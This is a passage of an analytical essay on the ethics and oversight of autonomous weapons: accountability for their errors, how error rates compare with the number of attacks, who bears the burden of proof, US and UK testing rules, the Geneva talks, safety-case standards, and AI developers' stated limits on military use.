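Not all critics of autonomous weapons reject every use. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds that the usual criticisms don't rule out limited uses against particular kinds of target, and he looks to the idea of respect for a deeper objection.

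### Whether an accurate machine needs to kill

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood grants all of supporters' claims about accuracy but argues that they count against making the robots lethal. If a robot aims better than any sniper, has no need to protect itself and can walk right up to an enemy, it would rarely need to kill him. Wood concludes that making it lethal would violate the rule against weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". He has no objection to autonomous weapons that disable people without killing them.

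One reply to Wood's argument is that recognising an enemy and disabling him are separate abilities. A machine might identify a gunman at 500 metres but have only a bullet that could stop him in time. The argument also has little bearing on air defence, where the target is usually a missile. But it does account for the severity of errors, which an error rate leaves out. If a robot wrongly disables a farmer, he will probably survive, so two weapons with the same error rate could do very different amounts of harm.

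### Who answers for the mistakes

In a 2007 paper, Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. But the aircraft's designers built it to act in ways they could not predict, its commander did not order the attack, and nobody can punish a machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

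Simpson and Müller answer with the example of child soldiers. A warlord who arms a ten-year-old is responsible for the child's killings, because giving him the gun was wrong. People who deploy a weapon that isn't competent to choose targets are responsible in the same way. The ICRC agrees that responsibility stays with people. An earlier version of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), rejects the idea that the weapon itself decides, since a human always makes the decision to launch it.

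*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) predicts that the operator will be liable in some situations and a defence contractor in others. It also lists as a benefit that fewer young soldiers would carry the guilt and psychological harm of killing. That would help the soldiers, but a critic could describe the same change as the spreading of responsibility that worries the ICRC.

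Simpson and Müller concede that some deaths would be nobody's fault. Suppose regulators correctly judge that a weapon may attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, because nothing safer is possible. The engineers build it to that standard and the commander uses it as instructed. When it kills that one non-combatant, nobody has done anything wrong, just as nobody is to blame if a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. The weapon's owner may still owe compensation, as a drug company might if a useful malaria drug makes a few patients hallucinate.

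Human soldiers also kill people through honest mistakes, as at Kunar, so the lack of a culprit is not a problem unique to machines.

But with a machine, assigning blame fairly requires knowing how often it errs. Simpson and Müller observe that you can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether a drug causes more hallucinations than it should. The same is true of using one family's deaths to judge whether a weapon makes more errors than regulators allowed. Unless someone has set a limit and measured the weapon's error rate, investigators often won't be able to tell an unavoidable failure from negligence. A state could partly solve this by accepting legal liability for every wrongful death, whoever was at fault. Simpson and Müller suggest that such a rule might also save lives by giving people a reason to prevent errors.

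### Error rate and total harm

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because

harmful errors = error rate × number of attacks

A machine with a lower error rate than people can still make more harmful errors if it leads an army to attack more often. If people make 1,000 attacks with an error rate of 2 percent, they make 20 harmful errors. If a machine has an error rate of 1 percent, but its low cost and speed lead the army to make 3,000 attacks, the total is 30. In Somalia, alleged US strikes rose 2.4-fold after Maven arrived, so the share of harmful strikes would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the number of harmful strikes from rising.

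Simpson and Müller's first condition accounts for this, because they compare the risk from all of a force's operations, not from a single attack. The machine that makes 30 errors would therefore fail their test despite its lower error rate. They consider serious, but leave open, what they call the "threshold objection", that leaders may start wars more readily if machines do the fighting. A trial of the weapon could not detect this effect.

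Attacking more often is sometimes justified, though. If an enemy fires three times as many missiles at a city, an air-defence battery should fire three times as often. The extra errors must then be weighed against the deaths the battery prevents by stopping the missiles.

Weapons that run the same program can also all make the same mistake at once, and an average error rate hides this risk. Imagine two weapons that each make 1,000 attacks per war and have a long-run error rate of 1 percent. The first makes unrelated mistakes, so it makes about 10 errors in every war and rarely more than 20. The second works perfectly in 99 wars out of 100, but in the remaining war it mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian buses and civilian buses for enemy vehicles, so all 1,000 attacks are errors. An army would have good reason to prefer the first weapon, even though the error rates are equal.

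The ICRC describes a similar danger with drone swarms. If none of the drones can recognise surrender, they might keep attacking soldiers who have given up until none survive.

The best reply is that an army can stop a weapon before it repeats an error too often. If the weapon must pause after every 50 attacks until someone has checked the results, a hidden fault could cause about 50 errors instead of 1,000. The ICRC recommends limits of this kind on the number of strikes, the area and the duration. These limits work only if someone can check the results, which may be impossible when jamming has cut off the drones.

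### Shorter wars and lighter weapons

Supporters can reply that the extra attacks might prevent other harm. Faster and more precise attacks could end a war sooner, or replace shells and large bombs that kill many people around the target. Both effects are plausible, but demonstrating them requires evidence other than a low error rate.

Suppose 1,000 artillery strikes would kill 100 civilians, and 3,000 attacks by small autonomous drones would kill 60. If the drones replace the artillery, 40 fewer civilians die. But if commanders use the drones and still order half of the artillery strikes, 110 civilians die, 10 more than with artillery alone. Lavender reportedly led to additional attacks in this way.

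An army could find out whether a new weapon replaces heavier ones by having commanders record, before each attack, what they would have done without it. Some would exaggerate, so a better test would be to give the weapon to randomly chosen units and compare the total civilian harm in their areas, including harm from artillery and aircraft, with the total in similar areas without the weapon.

It would be much harder to show that the weapon shortens wars. If it halves the error rate but triples the number of attacks, the harm each month rises by half, and the war must be at least a third shorter to keep the total from rising. There are few wars to compare, and a quick victory may come from a weak opponent or better generals. The enemy may get the same weapons, and then both sides could attack faster without either winning sooner. An army should therefore not count a shorter war as a benefit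 until it has good evidence from actual fighting.

### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It often will be, since distinguishing an error rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes about 2,300 engagements in each group being compared. In the meantime, the army may use the weapon if the burden falls on those who want to prohibit it, but not if it falls on those who want to deploy it.

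One reason to place the burden of proof on the army is that it imposes the risk on people who have not agreed to it. This is why Simpson and Müller want testing before any licence. The army also controls most of the evidence, including launch records, sensor data and the weapon itself, so a villager or a campaign group could hardly prove that the weapon is unsafe. Wood argues that international law already requires states to show that a weapon complies before they use it. Heller, who is much more hopeful about the technology, also places the burden on the state.

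The argument for placing the burden of proof on those who want a ban is that a ban could also kill people. Trabucco and Heller argue that efforts to ban these machines are unethical because the machines may eventually comply with the law better than soldiers, so a ban might make war more violent than necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because machines may also turn out worse than soldiers, in which case allowing them would make war more violent. But the argument does show that a permanent ban on every future machine needs more support than a refusal to approve a weapon that hasn't been properly tested.

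Supporters of an early ban reply that proof of harm may come too late. The ICRC believes that some of the most effective prohibitions, including the one on blinding lasers, came before armies widely used the weapons. ICRC (2026) reported that in November 2026 states again failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) also makes an empirical claim, that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. This claim needs the same evidence as the opposite claim, including a human baseline and the number of attacks. A list of terrible incidents can't establish it. The ethical objection doesn't depend on this claim, so the ICRC could drop it and still support a ban.

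A third possibility is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from current practice. This sounds neutral and works well in some settings. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, so anyone who wants to abolish them should explain how sailors would react in time. But a state could escape the burden of proof by deploying a weapon before justifying it, because using the weapon would then be current practice. After the war in Iran, for example, Maven's supporters could say that working without it was the departure from current practice.

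The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to use the weapon. They should have to meet it separately for each kind of target and setting, because evidence that a weapon is safe to use against submarines does not show that it is safe in a market. CNA suggests that militaries first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water, and learn from the results before trying harder settings.

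### The cost of waiting

If the machine is safer, people will die because the army waited for proof. Suppose that soldiers make 500 attacks a month with an error rate of 2 percent, and that the machine's true rate is 1 percent. Each month of delay then results in 5 additional harmful errors. A silent trial of 2,300 cases would take about four and a half months, which means about 23 additional errors. Defenders of the trial should count these errors against it.

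The machine might also be worse than the soldiers. If its true rate is 4 percent, using it adds 10 errors a month. An army that deploys it without good measurements may not notice for years, and after five years the machine would have made 600 additional errors. If the army believes that the machine is better with probability q, and these are the only two possibilities, waiting for the trial causes less expected harm when

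23 × q < 600 × (1 − q)

Skipping the trial makes sense only if q is above about 96 percent, so an army would need to be almost certain. That threshold depends on the invented figures. If good monitoring would expose a bad machine within three months, deploying it would cause only 30 additional errors, and the threshold would fall to 57 percent.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the army uses the time to test whether the machine makes fewer errors than soldiers. If it does, five years of delay without a trial would lead to 300 additional errors, and the army would know no more than when it started. The army can also reduce errors during the delay by giving soldiers the machine's advice, if an exercise has shown that they make fewer errors with it. Each month of delay then adds only the difference between the errors soldiers make with the machine's help and those the machine would make alone.

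In an emergency, the army may not have time for a trial. If missiles are already falling on a city and only an automatic battery can react fast enough, a four-month delay endangers the people there more than an imperfectly tested weapon does. A commander could reasonably use the battery there, with friendly aircraft kept well away, and still refuse to let it choose targets on the ground.

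## What proof existing rules demand

Governments already have rules for deciding whether an automated weapon may be used. The main ones are the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, the legal reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and Britain's policy on AI in defence, JSP 936. None of them requires a weapon to have a lower rate of harmful errors than soldiers before it can be used.

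| Rule | Comparison with people | Who judges | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not required | Senior Pentagon officials, with exemptions | Not routine |
| Article 36 review | Not required | The state that wants the weapon | No duty to publish |
| JSP 936 | No fixed human benchmark | Officials in the Ministry of Defence | Not routine |

### The Pentagon's directive

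The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in three things. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or seek the operator's input. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

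These requirements are sensible, but a weapon can meet the first and still make more harmful errors than soldiers. If engineers expect it to misidentify 5 percent of vehicles and it does so in tests, it works as expected, even if soldiers would misidentify only 2 percent. The policy also doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 10 percent after 30 error-free trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

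The Pentagon could add a comparison with human performance without rewriting the directive. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and he could set the threshold at the human error rate for the same task.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. All of them work for the department that wants the weapon. If developers later change the algorithms, targets or setting so much that the approval no longer covers the weapon, it must be approved again. This partly deals with the problem of new software versions, although someone has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new approval.

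The directive doesn't require senior approval for some weapons, including those that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. That covers the Phalanx, and probably a Patriot battery in automatic mode guarding a base against missiles. The exemption is defensible, since these weapons have to react quickly and still go through ordinary testing. But it also means the type of weapon with the best-documented harmful errors can skip the directive's strictest check.

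Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. As of 2019, Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and an official would not comment on individual systems.

The directive may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

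The update's most important decision is whether to cover software that chooses targets for other weapons. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and CSIS writes that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or munition. On that reading, Maven could support 13,500 strikes without a senior review. CSIS wants the definition to include such software once it can select and engage targets by itself. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

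The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses would be an improvement, but to calculate an error rate the Pentagon would also need figures on how much the weapons were used.

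### Legal reviews and Britain's policy

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews.

Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They need test results to judge this, because a weapon that strikes at random is unlawful everywhere. But the law sets no maximum error rate, so the machine in the market example could still pass review even though it made more harmful errors there than people did.

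The state reviews its own weapon and has no duty to publish the result. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because details of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. The rate at which the weapon misses real targets is especially sensitive, because enemy fighters could use it to estimate their chances of getting through. The rate of wrongful attacks is less useful to them, so a state could more easily publish it.

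Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including software that only advises people. Defence organisations must name senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and manage a system's safety and reliability throughout its life. The policy does not set a human error rate that a targeting system must beat. But because it covers advisory software, British officials could use it to require a test of people alone, software alone, and people using the software.

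### The office that tests American weapons

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. It is independent of the services that buy the weapons, and the directive makes it responsible for judging whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards.

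In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. He said the changes would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests.

The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). (The audit's breakdown by department adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, but agrees on 30 afterwards.) By January 2026 there were 45 posts. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Starting from 126 posts, the office went from about two programmes per post to almost six after the cut, and then to about four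 by January 2026.

The list is shorter partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes, so not all of the drop is lost oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, which is a serious problem when testing autonomous weapons because jamming is a major reason for building them. The audit did not measure weapons' error rates, so it doesn't show that a dangerous weapon has got through testing.

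Weapons can also reach troops through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 such projects were on the oversight list, according to an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff told the auditors that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

In the letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, also objected that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. They cited a law that requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of a restricted report. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies of the old reports online.

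The Senate's draft bill would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. But the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Even if Congress required a comparison with human performance, the Pentagon might not have enough independent staff to check it.

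### The UN talks in Geneva

A treaty could require all its members to test weapons the same way. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider what *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) describes as a possible basis for a future agreement.

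Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November, states instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. A later meeting could adopt it as a binding protocol, but any single state could block that because decisions require consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

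The talks have produced only general language on testing. Principles that the treaty's members endorsed in 2019 make risk assessment part of the design, testing and deployment of such weapons. Drafts that the expert group circulated in 2025 also called for legal reviews and testing, but did not require the weapons to have a lower error rate than soldiers before being used.

States could add a duty to measure both rates without first agreeing on a ban. Russia has called the greater accuracy of weapons with AI "already clear", and it could use these measurements to prove that.

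### What a safety case contains

Engineers in railways, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often have to justify a system with a *safety case*, which consists of a claim about safety, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Britain's armed forces already use safety cases for their equipment.

For an air-defence battery in automatic mode, the claim might be that it will shoot down a friendly aircraft no more than once in 100,000 sorties. The argument could be that three things must go wrong together: the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the aircraft's identification signal fails, and the crew doesn't stop the launch. Suppose that tests put the chances at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in 2. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of all three is

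1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40,000

The claim fails, because the battery would shoot down friendly aircraft two and a half times as often as it allows. The true rate could be far worse, since the Patriot software of 2003 treated a missing signal as one of the signs of a missile. If the software mistakes 1 in 20 silent aircraft for missiles, the chance becomes

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/800

A single accuracy score would hide this link between the failures. A safety case sets out the argument in steps, so a critic can ask whether the engineers tested the software on aircraft with broken transponders.

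A safety case depends on the people who prepare it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was very poor, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. The US Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 was a similar mistake. Someone who gains nothing from a weapon's approval should therefore look for evidence against the claims in its safety case.

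### At least as safe overall

A safety case also needs a rule for how safe the system must be. A French railway rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable existing one. This is the closest of the established rules to the humanitarian claim for automated weapons.

For the air-defence battery, the existing system would be the same equipment with a person authorising each launch. The expected number of deaths in a campaign is

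F × p × a + T × (1 − s) × d

Here F is the number of friendly sorties, p is the chance per sortie that the battery shoots down the aircraft, and a is the number of people aboard. T is the number of enemy missiles, s is the chance that the battery stops each one, and d is the number of people killed by a missile that gets through. The invented figures below are for 40,000 sorties with two people in each aircraft, and 10 missiles that would each kill 10 people.

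| Expected in one campaign | Person authorises each launch | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down | 0.5 | 2 |
| Deaths in those aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Missiles that get through | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths on the ground | 40 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 41 | 14 |

Automatic mode easily passes the French rule, although it makes four times as many harmful errors, because the rule also counts the people a battery fails to protect. But aircrew would have the same complaint as the million people in Lenman's example.

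The result also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If it fires none, automatic mode causes four deaths instead of one and fails the test. With these figures, the two modes are equally safe if the enemy fires one missile. A commander who expects none should therefore keep a person in charge of each launch, and could switch to automatic mode when intelligence indicated a missile attack.

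The rule has two weaknesses for armies. If the existing system is bad, the new one can be bad too. The army also has to know how safe the existing system is, which requires a human baseline that most armies lack.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses a different standard. An employer must reduce risk *as far as reasonably practicable*. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

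This standard would require the battery's operators to list the available precautions and justify each one they left out, but not to compare the battery with an older system. The unit that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have struggled to justify the missing Mode 1 codes or the overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. Fixing either problem would probably have been a small burden compared with the loss of two lives. The battery could therefore have failed this standard even if automatic mode was safer overall than manual control.

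Delay is a harder case because waiting can also kill people. The 60-second wait that cut fratricide by 86 percent in the prewar simulations looks like a reasonable precaution before firing at aircraft, but it may not be before firing at ballistic missiles. In the example above, an 86 percent cut would save about 3.4 of the four people expected to die in friendly aircraft, but if waiting let one more missile through, 10 people would die on the ground. In that case, crews should wait before firing at aircraft but not at ballistic missiles. They could do this only if the software reliably distinguished the two, which it did not in 2003.

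An army might also exaggerate the burden of precautions that protect foreign civilians, who can't vote its leaders out or take part in the decision. An outside inspector can challenge a factory employer's judgment, and an army would need a similarly independent inspector with access to secret data.

The French rule would exclude a carefully designed weapon that still does more harm than soldiers, while the British rule would exclude one that does less harm than soldiers but could easily be made safer. Simpson and Müller's two conditions on the risk to non-combatants combine the two rules. A battery should have to meet both before an army leaves it in automatic mode.

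### Lewis's proposals

In a 2018 CNA paper, Larry Lewis proposes that states monitor how often autonomous weapons make mistaken engagements and compare that rate with the rate for other weapons. The current rules include no such direct comparison. Under his proposal, states would apply something like the French rule after a weapon enters service, and would keep testing the weapon as enemies adapt and developers change its software.

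Comparing error rates between countries would be unreliable, because some armies look much harder for their errors than others. The comparison would work better within a single army, with the same investigators checking both kinds of weapon. It would also need an outside auditor, since the army would be reporting its own mistakes.

People may die while an army monitors a weapon in combat to collect data. Lewis's advice to begin where civilians are few would reduce that risk. An army could start under water, for example, where a fault would be much less likely to kill a civilian, and learn whether the weapon navigates properly, stays in its area and stops when ordered.

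But an army can't learn whether a weapon tells farmers from fighters by using it in a place without farmers. A good record under water could even do harm by making commanders overconfident. Before each stage, the army should decide what result would justify the next, and it should run a silent trial in each new setting before letting the weapon fire there.

### What AI developers say

Some developers of general-purpose AI models have been more cautious than the governments that want to use them. In February 2026, while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the leading AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not reject such weapons on principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted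 Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

The statement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models well and was putting government business at risk. But Amodei gave no error rate for the models or for soldiers, so readers can't tell how far short he thought the models fell. He was also writing about general-purpose models, so his judgment doesn't apply directly to a purpose-built system such as the Phalanx. Models have improved since then, which is a reason to test them again before assuming the problem is gone.

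OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same month. In its published account, the company said it would not allow its models to direct autonomous weapons and would provide the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. The contract language it released was narrower. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cited Directive 3000.09 on testing. That directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve every attack, so the strength of this restriction depends on a policy that the Pentagon is now rewriting.
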